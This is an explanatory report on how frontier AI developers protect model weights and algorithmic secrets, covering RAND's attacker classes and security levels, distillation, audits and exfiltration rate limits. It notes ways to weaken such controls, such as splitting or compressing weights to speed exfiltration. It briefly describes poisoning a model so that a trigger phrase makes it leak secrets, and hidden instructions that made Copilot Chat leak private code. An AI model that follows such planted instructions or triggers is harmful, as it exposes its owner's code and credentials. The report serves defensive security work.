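# Security Frameworks and Audit Requirements for Frontier AI Developers

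## What is protected and what security assurance means

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training such a model takes a specialist team, months of research and tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. The finished model, which is stored as a very large file of numbers, and the know-how that went into making it are both worth stealing. Competitors have commercial reasons to want them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, gives another reason to protect the file: if future models pose risks to national security, their theft endangers the public as well as the company.

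Security means protecting these assets. Security assurance is the separate task of producing evidence from which someone else, such as a board member or regulator, can reasonably conclude that the protection works.

### Model weights

Model weights are the numerical parameters that a model learns in training. Software uses billions of these numbers to compute a reply to a user's question, and anyone with a copy of the file that contains them can do the same on their own machines. Helen Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, put the file for today's leading models at several terabytes (trillions of bytes). Toner heads a security research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board.

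A thief who steals a model's weights can run the model without having to train it. RAND listed only two other requirements, computing power and the model's architecture (the structure into which the weights fit), and a thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. RAND estimated that running a model costs less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), while reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. These figures describe models that are now old, and the price per token assumes the thief can get suitable hardware, but the gap is so wide that even large corrections would not close it.

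The thief also escapes the supervision of the developer, which can watch for misuse and block it when the model runs on its own servers. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the security measures introduced with Claude Opus 4, says the main danger of theft is that an attacker could run the model elsewhere, beyond the company's monitoring, for as long as it took. Unlimited use matters because the misuse Anthropic had in mind, help with building biological and similar weapons, would mostly require long and repeated exchanges.

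Some developers publish their weights on purpose. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that users run and adapt these models on their own hardware and can remove the safeguards. Once weights are public, whether through deliberate release or a leak, guarding the developer's copy achieves nothing. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

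### Algorithmic secrets

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), calls them algorithmic insights and sorts them by the stage at which they apply. Some improve the initial training, such as a new architecture or a better way of cleaning data. Others apply after it. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to steer further training, though this technique has long been public. A third group makes a finished model cheaper or more capable in use. The definition excludes weights, raw datasets and public general knowledge, unless a company has built that knowledge into a proprietary implementation.

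Stealing a training recipe gives the thief the ability to build better models across several generations, though not a model to run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this a "generative advantage". For example, someone who stole the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback before its publication would not have gained a model, but could have made all their later language models much more usable. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. On that trend, a rival whose methods are a year behind needs roughly three times the computing power for the same result.

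How much a thief gains from a stolen recipe depends on who the thief is. A well-equipped rival laboratory may gain more from it than from any single model, while a criminal gang with no data centre or engineers could do little with it except sell it. Some secrets also lose their value within weeks because other researchers find the same trick, while others stay valuable for years.

The two assets overlap because weights reveal some of the methods behind them, so someone who steals a model also gets part of the know-how. Someone who steals only the methods still has to pay for a training run to get weights. Plenty of valuable material falls outside both definitions. Toner told the Senate committee about three thefts, none of which, as she described them, involved a frontier model's weights. In 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and extracted details of how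 the company develops its technology, which are algorithmic secrets. Linwei Ding was convicted in January 2026 of taking confidential files while he worked at Google, and those files largely concerned the company's AI chips. In April 2026, hackers breached Mercor, which supplies training data to leading developers, and took four terabytes of data.

### Why size matters

An illustrative sum shows how differently the two assets behave. Suppose a model's weights fill 2 terabytes, a written training recipe fills 10 kilobytes, and an intruder can send data out of the company's network at 10 megabits (ten million bits) per second. A byte is eight bits, so:

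- Weights: 2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 ÷ 10⁷ bits per second = 1.6 million seconds, or about 18 days.
- Recipe: 10⁴ bytes × 8 ÷ 10⁷ bits per second = 0.008 seconds.

For the weights, the defender has more than two weeks to notice a steady, unexplained flow of data and cut it off. Anthropic has begun to limit outgoing traffic for this reason. The delay depends entirely on the limit being low, since at a gigabit per second, a hundred times faster, the same file leaves in under four and a half hours. A limit does not stop a thief who carries the weights out on a disk. Developers also cannot disconnect the machines that hold the weights, because customers expect those machines to answer them around the clock.

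No practical limit on network traffic protects the recipe, and a thief may not need a network to steal it. Toner observed that an algorithmic secret often comes down to a few sentences, perhaps one, and that researchers carry such secrets in their heads from one employer to the next. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's value and how easily a company can defend it. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, an idea compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

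Weights and know-how also differ in who needs access to them. Most people who work with a model never need to read the whole weights file, so the developer can keep it on a few servers behind an interface that returns only answers. But know-how has to circulate among the people who use it. It is in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and each additional colleague who needs it is another way it can leak.

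### Distillation

News coverage of "AI theft" in 2026 has mostly concerned distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, as Google did with its Gemini Flash models. The dispute is over competitors who distill a model against its owner's terms. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models.

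In a distillation campaign, the distiller poses as a customer, collects a model's answers and uses them as training data. It does not obtain the model's weights, and it still needs a model, a training process and computing power of its own. Toner said that distillation cannot steal a model wholesale, and she thought it unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep pace. Political language is less precise about the difference between distillation and theft. The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation* covers a White House memo on the practice and a bill named the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act.

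One variant comes closer to taking a secret because it targets the reasoning that many models produce before they answer, which developers hide from customers. OpenAI said on 30 September 2026 that it had disrupted a campaign to extract this reasoning, with related activity across more than 15,000 users, according to International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Even here, the attacker collects a model's output one request at a time and does not obtain the training recipe.

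The distinction matters because the defences hardly overlap. Anthropic claims in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), based on its own early evidence, that it has cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Even if that is right, it has no bearing on whether an intruder could copy the weights file, and perfect protection of the file would not stop customers from distilling the model through heavy querying.

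### The vocabulary of checking

A control is a specific technical or procedural safeguard, such as a rule that a second employee must approve any request to read a model's weights. A security framework is a published catalogue of controls, such as NIST SP 800-53 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or of requirements for managing them, such as the international standard ISO 27001.

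A company chooses its controls based on a threat model, a structured account of who might attack, what they want and which routes they might use. Each distinct attack technique is called an attack vector. Examples include planting malware on an engineer's laptop and bribing an insider, someone who could misuse their legitimate access.

A control can fail in its design or in its operation. Suppose the approval rule lets the person making the request pick the approver, so a manager can pick a subordinate who would never refuse. Even if everyone follows this rule, it doesn't address the risk it is meant for and the weights are still exposed, so it lacks design effectiveness. Now suppose the rule names a sensible approver, but engineers skip the step whenever a system breaks down at night. The design is sound, but the rule lacks operating effectiveness because staff did not follow it over the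 period in question. An auditor can judge design largely by reading and reasoning, but has to look at records of what people did to judge operation.

CISA's *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020), a glossary from the US government's cybersecurity agency, defines an audit as an independent review, but some reviewers are more independent than others. A security team that checks its own work knows the systems best and has the most to lose if it finds problems. An internal audit department is separate from that team but reports to the same chief executive. An outside firm is more independent than either, though the company usually chooses and pays it. Outside auditors also need access to sensitive material that the company is trying to keep secret. Toner suggested that they work on the company's premises under a non-disclosure agreement.

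Audits examine arrangements and records, while penetration testers and red teams carry out attacks. A penetration test is a search for exploitable weaknesses in defined systems, such as the servers that answer customers. A red team starts from an attacker's goal, such as reaching the weights, and may pursue it by any route the rules allow, which could include deceiving staff or entering an office. NIST's *red team* glossary entry describes a group authorised to emulate a potential adversary's attack to show what impact a successful attack would have and what works for the defenders. NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach* entry adds that the defenders, known as the blue team, typically face the attack over a significant period and in realistic conditions.

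From here on, "red-teaming" means trying to break into an AI company. AI companies also use the word for trying to talk a model into giving harmful answers, and Anthropic uses it in both senses within a single document.

### The argument that the checks support

A developer that calls its weights secure relies on an argument with four premises, whether or not it states them. Toner uses the term "safety case" for a developer's account of why it believes its risk management is sufficient, and this argument is the equivalent for theft of the weights. The checks in the table come from the audit criterion in Anthropic's security standard, but the examples of failure are invented.

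| Premise | Check that supports it | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The threat model covers the attacks that matter. | Independent validation of the threat model | The list omits contractors' laptops. |
| 2. The chosen controls would stop those attacks. | Audit of the design of controls | The approval rule lets a manager choose a subordinate. |
| 3. Staff and systems in fact follow the controls. | Sampling-based audit of operating effectiveness | Engineers skip approval at night. |
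| 4. Capable testers found no remaining way in. | Red-teaming by recognised experts | The testers found a way in, or lacked the skill to look properly. |

The conclusion is that the asset is adequately protected. Anthropic's criterion calls for auditing the "design and implementation" of the security programme and lists three expected checks: validation of the threat model, sampling and expert testing. None of the three is specifically about design, so only the general phrase covers the premise that the controls would work if followed.

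No attack that matters will succeed if the premises about coverage, design and operation all hold: the threat model lists every such attack, a control would stop each one, and the controls are working. Strength in one premise cannot make up for weakness in another. For example, a sampling audit that finds perfect compliance is no help against an attack missing from the threat model.

The red team's result differs from the other evidence because it tests the whole chain at once. A successful break-in proves that something in the chain is false, while a failed one is weaker evidence whose strength depends on the team's skill. Suppose a reviewer is 90% confident in each of the three links, treats them as independent, and assumes that any broken link leaves a way in. Confidence in the whole chain is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. If a red team that would discover an existing way in six times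 out of ten finds nothing, Bayes' rule raises the reviewer's confidence to 0.73 ÷ (0.73 + 0.27 × 0.4), or about 87%. If the team would discover one only once in ten, confidence rises only to 75%. The numbers are made up, but the example shows why the testers' skill matters as much as whether a test took place. It also shows why even good results on every check fall short of certainty. When Anthropic announced its new protections, it explicitly declined to claim "total assurance".

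Nobody can test the conclusion until "adequately" is defined. Protection that stops a criminal gang may not stop an intelligence service, so RAND grades attackers and defences on matching five-step scales. The claim also needs a date, because an audit of last year's records covers only last year. Finally, the argument applies to one asset at a time. A company could pass all four checks for its weights while one of its researchers tells a friend the training recipe.

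## Security levels for model weights

A developer that claims its weights are secure has to specify which attackers they are secure against. In a 2024 report on model weights, RAND defined five classes of attacker, OC1 to OC5 (OC stands for operational capacity), and five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level should stop the attacker class with the same number. RAND based both scales on published sources and interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen of them were senior staff at frontier AI companies, so the companies whose security is graded on the scale had considerable influence over it. The others included six government specialists in information security and two experts on insider threats.

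### The attacker classes

RAND graded attacks by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and by the access and equipment that the attackers start with.

| Class | Label | People | Time | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 | Months | $1 million |
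| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

The labels are examples, and the definitions take precedence over them. A criminal gang whose operation matched the people, money and infrastructure of OC4 would count as OC4 even if no government had sent it. Each class includes all the capacities of the classes below it.

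Headcount and budget leave out much of what makes states dangerous. The rest of the OC5 definition, as set out in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), covers expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, and infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. Budgets can also mislead because people often price an attack by what its tools would cost to buy or develop, such as $500,000 for a flaw that lets an attacker run code through the Chrome browser. RAND pointed out that a state that already owns the tools pays far less to reuse them.

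### How RAND rated the attacks

RAND compiled 38 attack vectors in nine categories. It included a vector if there was evidence that someone had used it successfully in the real world, if several experts attested to cases that never became public, or if most of the experts who commented considered it new but likely to work. The vectors range from unpatched software and guessed passwords to bribery, planted job candidates and armed break-ins. Some are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. The list also includes distillation, because RAND counted mimicking a model as well as stealing it.

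Experts then scored the feasibility of each vector for each attacker class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each score is an estimate of how likely a single operation by that class is to succeed against an average technology company with only SL1 protection. An operation succeeds if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if stealing them still requires other techniques. Most experts commented on a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND describes the published scores as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion. RAND relied on evidence over expert opinion where the two conflicted.

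A defence against an attack vector enters the scale at the lowest security level whose matching attacker class scores above 1 for that vector. Hypothetically, if experts rated eavesdropping on a computer's electromagnetic emissions at 1 for OC1 to OC3, 2 for OC4 and 4 for OC5, shielding against it would enter at SL4. Eight of the 38 vectors are infeasible for attackers up to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company could reasonably ignore those eight only if it were planning for criminals and not for states.

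RAND revised the lists in repeated consultations, rather than following the rule mechanically, to allow for how measures interact and the need for several layers of defence. A bigger gap between the scores and the levels is that the scores describe how well attacks work against a weakly defended company. Readers can use them to identify which attacks need a defence, but they include no estimate of how well the recommended measures work.

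### What each level claims

Each of RAND's definitions begins with "a system that" and continues as follows, with RAND's own words in quotation marks.

| Level | Strength of the claim | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | "can likely thwart" | "amateur attempts" |
| SL2 | "can likely thwart" | "most professional opportunistic efforts", where the attackers make only a moderate effort or have no particular target |
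| SL3 | "can likely thwart" | "cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" |
| SL4 | "can likely thwart" | "most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions" |
| SL5 | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" | "most top-priority operations" of the institutions with the greatest cyber capabilities |

The definition of SL5 is worded more weakly than those of the lower levels. Up to SL4, a system will probably stop the attackers specified for its level, whereas at SL5 someone could plausibly claim that it will.

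A system that thwarts "most" operations can still lose its weights if it is attacked often enough. OC4 includes states that can run such operations more than 100 times a year. If a system has a 95% chance of defeating each attempt and faces 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

RAND also drew up a benchmark for each level, listing the minimum measures it estimated a system at that level would need in addition to those for the levels below. SL1 consists of ordinary good practice, such as multifactor authentication and basic security training. At SL2, the company keeps weights only on servers, monitors the copies on its network, and brings in outside reviewers. At SL3, staff can reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard, and sensitive actions need more than one person's approval.

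SL4 protections must hold even if attackers can defeat any software, so the critical ones have to be in hardware, including a physical limit on how fast data can leave. At SL5, weights not in production use stay on a network with no outside connection. The number of independent security layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable and expected that reaching it would require help from the national security community. Nevo, who led the 2024 study, later wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a highly capable state's priority operation. Among other measures, Nevo proposes government-owned data centres built to SL5, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

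All of this concerns weights. RAND has since applied the same five attacker classes to algorithmic secrets, which need levels of their own.

### Benchmarks and auditable standards

Security teams can compare themselves with a benchmark, but an auditable standard must be precise enough that two competent people who look at the same evidence should agree on whether a company meets each requirement. RAND stated that its benchmarks were "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and their wording is too vague for most auditors to apply. For example, software update management is "moderately frequent" at SL1, "frequent" at SL2 and "very frequent" at SL3, so a company that takes three weeks to install an urgent fix could argue that it meets any of the three.

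The claim "we are at SL3" can therefore mean either that the company would probably stop an OC3 attacker or that it has implemented everything on the SL3 list. A company might nominally have every listed measure but have forgotten a backup of the weights on an old server. RAND warned about this case, since a thief who finds the extra copy can bypass an otherwise comprehensive defence. Another company might lack the decoy systems on the SL3 list but catch intruders another way. It could meet the definition without completing the list, because RAND accepts that an organisation can reach similar goals by slightly different means.

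The framework's looseness was partly deliberate, because a security team that is given too many specific rules works through the list of requirements and neglects the weak points of its own systems. But if a framework leaves too much open, a company can follow it and still be insecure.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) takes a much more prescriptive approach. It proposes a standardised framework of 262 controls against organised cybercrime and insiders, adapted from NIST SP 800-53. The 2024 tables have only about a hundred short entries for SL1 to SL3 combined, so the new framework is probably far more detailed.

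The 262 controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND rates as highly feasible. At most 30 of the original 38 vectors would qualify under the earlier scores, because only OC4 or OC5 could manage the other eight. RAND has therefore changed either its list or its way of counting.

RAND designed the SL3 controls so that a company could introduce them step by step within six to 12 months. A company with thousands of staff and several cloud providers may need longer.

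Even precise controls need enforcement. In a separate study, RAND examined how the nuclear, chemical and health-care sectors get companies to adopt security standards, and identified four features of the regime around those standards as critical to compliance. The 262 controls could give an auditor specific requirements to test, but a developer still has to give the auditor access and act on the findings.

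### The draft standard for SL5

Thiergart and colleagues started with SL5, the highest level. They wrote their draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that wants frontier developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. The Task Force thanks security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI among its contributors, but notes that being listed does not imply endorsement.

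Version 0.1 has 43 controls in ten families. The total is far below RAND's 262 because the draft covers only measures that a company must start years ahead, such as constructing secure buildings and influencing chip design. SL5 also requires most of the controls in existing high-security baselines, which later versions will map.

The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53. Many of NIST's controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in, and Thiergart and colleagues reprint the text, fill some of the blanks and add guidance. For example, NIST tells organisations to use diverse technologies for whichever components they choose. The draft specifies at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, at the edge of each site, which an auditor can check by looking at the equipment.

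Other controls are much easier to meet. Ten of the 43 mainly refer the reader to a separate NIST guide on supply chains. Where the draft leaves a blank, the company chooses the value. The company's own chief security officer or site manager certifies its secure facilities, even though these have to resist the world's best intelligence services. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance.

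The company runs a network with no connection to the outside world and keeps its most sensitive models in "weight enclaves" within that network. Each enclave occupies a single site and runs only code that the company has tested and signed. At least two cleared people must be present in the secure rooms at all times, and interlocking doors prevent anyone from following a colleague in. Shielded racks cut electromagnetic emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. The chips must protect the weights even from the computer that hosts them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips cannot fully do this because their memory isolation depends on the host's processor.

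Outside customers could not query a model on such a network. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company whose models do AI research internally and are worth more for that research than for sale. The draft therefore does not solve the problem RAND raised in 2024 of defending a model that the public can query over the internet.

It is also unclear whether a private company can vet its staff well enough. The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels, with rescreening every 13 months at the highest level, but Thiergart and colleagues concede that adequate vetting for this threat may require government involvement.

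### One attack, from threat to evidence

A zero-day is a software flaw that the vendor does not know about and so has not fixed. RAND lists direct access to zero-days at scale as a separate attack vector. An attacker with a large stock of them may be able to take over a machine that holds the weights, even if the company installs updates promptly.

Thiergart and colleagues plan for a case in which the attacker gets in and nobody notices. Their control, which adapts NIST's SC-7(10) on preventing exfiltration, requires hardware that caps the rate at which data can leave a weight enclave. The company sets the cap according to the size of the model and the patience of the attacker. Take weights of 2 terabytes and an attacker prepared to wait two years:

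- 1.6 × 10¹³ bits ÷ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 250,000 bits per second.

At about four bytes per token, this allows some 7,800 tokens a second, or about 150 simultaneous conversations at 50 tokens a second each. That may be enough for an internal research team, but not for a public service with millions of users. The method also depends on the weights being much larger than anything that legitimately needs to leave, and the draft calls for other controls when the weights are smaller than that.

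An assessor checking whether the cap protects the weights would ask for several kinds of evidence. For the design, the company should provide a map of every route out of the enclave and the calculation behind the cap. The assessor should check that calculation closely, because an intruder could first store the weights at lower numerical precision, and a file a quarter of the size would take six months to extract instead of two years. If four enclaves hold the same model, an intruder in all of them could also cut the time to six months by taking a quarter of the weights from each.

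To check how the device was operated, the assessor would want the measured traffic for the whole audit period and a record of every change to the device's settings, including who approved it. Transfers too large for the capped link have to travel on encrypted disks, which also need records, so staff will sometimes carry weights out of an enclave as part of their normal work.

Finally, the company should be able to show the results of a test in which people with full control of a machine inside the enclave tried to send out a dummy file as large as the weights. NIST's control requires such exfiltration tests but lets the organisation decide how often to run them. Thiergart and colleagues do not specify a frequency either, and they leave the specific bandwidth thresholds as an open question. A company could therefore set a high bandwidth cap, test it once in five years and still claim to comply.

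Experts whom RAND interviewed disagreed about whether rate limits are worthwhile. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that need not get in the way of legitimate use, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

### Expert judgement and the public record of theft

A record of attempted and successful thefts would be the best foundation for a scale like this, but the public record is thin. The leaks RAND cited in 2024 involved models that Meta and Mistral had already shared with outsiders, so nobody had to break into either company. Neither RAND in 2024 nor Toner in her 2026 Senate testimony named a confirmed theft of weights that a frontier developer was keeping closed.

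A lack of public reports is weak evidence that no theft of model weights has happened. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Sophisticated intruders also tend to stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them. A developer might not know that its weights had been stolen, or might know and not announce it.

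The security levels rest on expert judgement, and the experts disagreed most about the top two. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3. For the top two levels, some believed that the SL3 benchmark would stop every attacker, while others held that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Ratings varied especially widely for zero-days at scale and for side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as a machine's electromagnetic emissions. The experts mostly agreed that they did not know how to rate attacks specific to AI systems.

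RAND reasonably replies that relying only on detected attacks would systematically underestimate the most capable attackers, because they are the ones who avoid detection. Having no shared scale would also be worse, because each company would rely on its own judgement, and companies can reach very different conclusions about what robust security requires.

This defends the use of expert opinion but does not make all the levels equally trustworthy. There is a fair consensus on what SL2 and SL3 require, but a company that claims SL4 is claiming to have done what informed people thought sensible after considerable argument. RAND thinks that if the judgements are wrong, they are more likely to underrate the threat than overrate it. Most of the analysis of state attacks also assumes a foreign attacker, so a company whose own government might raid it would be harder to protect.

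### Insiders and crime syndicates in one class

RAND's OC3 category includes both disgruntled employees and world-renowned criminal hacking groups. An employee already has access, which a hacking group may lack despite its tools and time, but may have no hacking skill. RAND grouped them because robust defence against either requires a similar investment. The defences only partly overlap, so the SL3 benchmark includes both sets of measures.

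A company that has kept out every criminal group for years but lets 200 engineers read the whole weights file does not reach SL3, because it has neglected insiders. The "or" in SL3's definition, "cybercrime syndicates or insider threats", might suggest that stopping one of them is enough, but the benchmark requires the measures against both. The threat model for SL2 leaves insiders out, even though RAND considered them one of the biggest risks at that level. The company therefore gets the same grade as one that could stop neither criminal groups nor insiders, and a reader who sees only "SL2" cannot tell them apart.

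Experts disagree about whether 200 people with access is too many. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to roughly the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND proposes to address this by changing the kind of access, so that more of the staff work through an interface without ever receiving the weight file.

An attacker's access and capability can also come from different sources. A foreign intelligence service might get an agent hired, who would then have both an employee's access and OC5 backing. The scale allows for this because higher classes include the capabilities of lower ones. But controls that work against an angry engineer acting alone may fail against an agent with professional training and support.

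Still, the grouping has the merit of making the scores cautious as a basis for planning. RAND scored each attack vector for whichever OC3 actor was best at it, so the scores describe a composite opponent with the gang's tools and the employee's access. Most real opponents in the class would be weaker.

### Attackers with AI tools

The attacker classes depend partly on how much skilled labour an operation involves, and AI tools let fewer people do the same work. An OC4 operation has about ten times as many people and ten times as much money as an OC3 operation. A gang of ten whose tools multiplied each member's output tenfold would match an OC4 operation in labour. Nevo expects AI to strengthen less-resourced attackers in this way. Defenders can use the same tools, but Nevo thinks they will tend to adopt them later because they have to evaluate and approve each one and coordinate its introduction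 across critical systems.

The definitions arguably cover this already. An operation's class depends on how many people its capability is comparable to, however few actually take part, so the gang moves up the scale. That keeps the scale consistent but does little to help a developer that chose SL3 because it was worried about criminals, since SL3 still describes protection against OC3 and the criminals are now in a higher class.

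Labour is only part of what separates the classes. Software will not give a gang a wiretap on a telecoms network or an agent inside a chip factory. AI tools probably help most with finding and exploiting flaws in code, so the same gang might operate at OC4 for zero-days and at OC3 for almost everything else, and a single class number would describe it badly. RAND advises readers to adapt their defences where an attacker differs from its class, and the scores for individual vectors make that possible. But the 2024 scores describe what was feasible then, and RAND warned that some could change substantially. A developer that relies on them in late 2026 should at least have the software vectors scored again.

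## Security levels for algorithmic secrets

RAND's security levels for model weights rely on keeping the weights on a few servers, which is impossible for know-how that dozens of researchers use every day. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore published a separate scale for algorithmic secrets. Its five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) use the same five attacker classes as the levels for weights.

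The evidence comes mainly from 20 experts. Ten met in San Francisco for two days in May 2025, and the other ten took part asynchronously. Eight experts gave longer interviews. Four of the 20 specialised in security engineering, four in security leadership, three in human intelligence (spying that works through people), and only one in AI research.

The experts judged, yes or no, whether each class of attacker could carry out each attack and whether defences would help. The RAND team converted these judgements into five-point scores and looked for levels where the defences seemed too weak or too strong for the attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for the full scores, but it covers a different subject, so outsiders cannot check how close the votes were.

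### Four properties of a secret

How hard a secret is to keep depends on its size, who needs access to it, the medium it exists in, and how much outsiders can observe.

Size means how much information the secret contains. An employee can memorize a short trick, but a complete training pipeline may require tens of thousands of lines of code, so a thief would need the files.

Limiting how many people know a secret can greatly reduce the chance of a leak. As a hypothetical example, suppose each person who knows a whole recipe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, deliberately or by accident. If 300 people know it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%, compared with about 2% if 20 people know it. The real benefit of a short list would be smaller, because an attacker who knew the 20 names would concentrate on them.

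The relevant attacks depend on where an algorithmic secret is held. Malware can copy source code, but to get an idea that exists only in someone's head, an attacker has to talk to that person or hire them.

Observability is how much outsiders can learn about a secret from the product itself. Internal security cannot protect a secret that anyone can infer from the finished model. For example, rivals could see that some models reason before they answer, and could start copying the idea. A subtle change to the training process, however, may leave no visible trace.

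Each level describes how a company should protect everything it considers sensitive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues chose this approach over assigning controls to types of secret because the same secret often exists in several media at once. Letting the company decide what is sensitive leaves a large gap, since it could label only one document as sensitive, guard it to ISL4 standards and let its researchers discuss everything else in an open chat channel. A claim to have reached a given ISL therefore means little without a list of the secrets it covers.

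### How secrets leak

The study lists 44 attack vectors, 38 of which come from RAND's work on model weights. Five of the six new ones involve people revealing, overhearing or seeing secrets: former employees, elicitation, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, and looking over someone's shoulder. The sixth is planting poisoned data in a model's training set so that the model later leaks secrets when triggered by, for example, a particular phrase or date.

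Elicitation is conversation designed to draw out information without the other person noticing. AI researchers are easy targets because they are used to discussing their work openly and may not know which details their employer considers secret. A friendly question after a conference talk may be enough to get a researcher to reveal one.

The experts consistently ranked human intelligence as the most serious category of threat. They also judged several attacks feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. These include using exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured systems, tricking staff, learning from former employees and tampering with open-source software. Most of these attacks succeed because the defender made a mistake, so a company that spends heavily on exotic defences can still lose a secret to an amateur.

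Attackers can also obtain secrets simply by looking. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 Ponemon Institute experiment in which authorised testers tried to collect sensitive information by sight at 46 companies. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and 49% took less than 15 minutes. The experiment is a decade old and did not focus on AI laboratories, but an open-plan office with whiteboards has the same weakness.

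A company's own AI tools can also leak its algorithmic secrets. A coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may suggest one team's secret method to an engineer on another team who has no permission to see it. In 2025, researchers showed that hidden instructions could make GitHub's Copilot Chat leak code and passwords from private repositories. Security staff at frontier AI companies told RAND that they worry about attacks through AI systems.

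### The five levels

Each level includes the measures from the levels below it and from the matching level for weights, so ISL3 requires SL3. A company can still choose a higher level for its weights (such as SL4) than for its secrets (such as ISL2) if it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights.

The main principle is compartmentalisation, which means dividing know-how into separate compartments and letting each person see only the ones they need. An intruder who breaks into one compartment gets only part of the company's knowledge, and few employees know enough to give away all of it.

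At **ISL1**, the company monitors its laptops and servers for intrusions, keeps experimental models off the public internet, and has staff sign confidentiality agreements that cover algorithmic secrets. But it does not compartmentalize research, so anyone with a working login can read any team's work, and one stolen password exposes all of it.

**ISL2** adds an informal need-to-know rule. Managers share sensitive research only with the teams that need it, and anyone who wants wider access has to justify it. When someone leaves, the company cuts off their access, recovers their devices and asks them to confirm that they have returned or deleted any data in personal accounts. The study is inconsistent about whether ISL2 includes lists of authorised people, which an auditor would need to know. One summary table includes them at ISL2, but the detailed benchmark introduces them at ISL3.

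**ISL3** makes the compartments formal. Each has a list of named members, which the login system enforces, and a codeword that reveals nothing about the compartment's contents. Software monitors transfers between compartments and raises an alert when someone collects material from several of them.

The company also needs an insider-threat programme at this level, because a thief may need only one knowledgeable employee. The company screens new staff and randomly checks desks and devices. It also runs software that learns each employee's normal behaviour and flags departures from it. It bans personal devices and USB sticks for sensitive work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think an ordinary company can do this, since security-conscious defence contractors already do similar things.

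**ISL4** gives each compartment its own encryption keys, so an intruder who controls every server in one compartment still cannot read the files of another. The operating system tracks copies of sensitive files and stops them from reaching unauthorised destinations. The company may also use canary traps, giving each reader a slightly different version of a document so that it can trace a leaked copy to its source.

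The ISL4 rules also cover employees' private lives. Staff need approval for some foreign travel, and those with the most sensitive access must disclose relationships that could expose them to pressure. People in powerful roles must take holidays, partly because a stand-in might notice something wrong.

**ISL5** puts the most sensitive compartments in isolated buildings that meet the US government's standard for rooms holding its most closely guarded intelligence. Staff work in only one such compartment, never remotely, and may have to live on site. They need clearance under a single country's vetting system or an equivalent check. The benchmark rules out routine sharing with foreign nationals. A company may need government help to vet people this way, and the buildings can take years to construct and accredit.

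### One recipe in three forms

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an imaginary company that has found a way to train models with much less computing power than its rivals need. A researcher on the data team wants to know how well this method works with different mixes of training data.

Without security measures, a colleague pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and the researcher downloads it to her laptop. At ISL2, the head of the recipe team sends her a summary that answers only her question. At ISL3, an authorised colleague writes the summary and sends it through a logged channel, and the monitoring system raises an alert because the two compartments have never exchanged anything.

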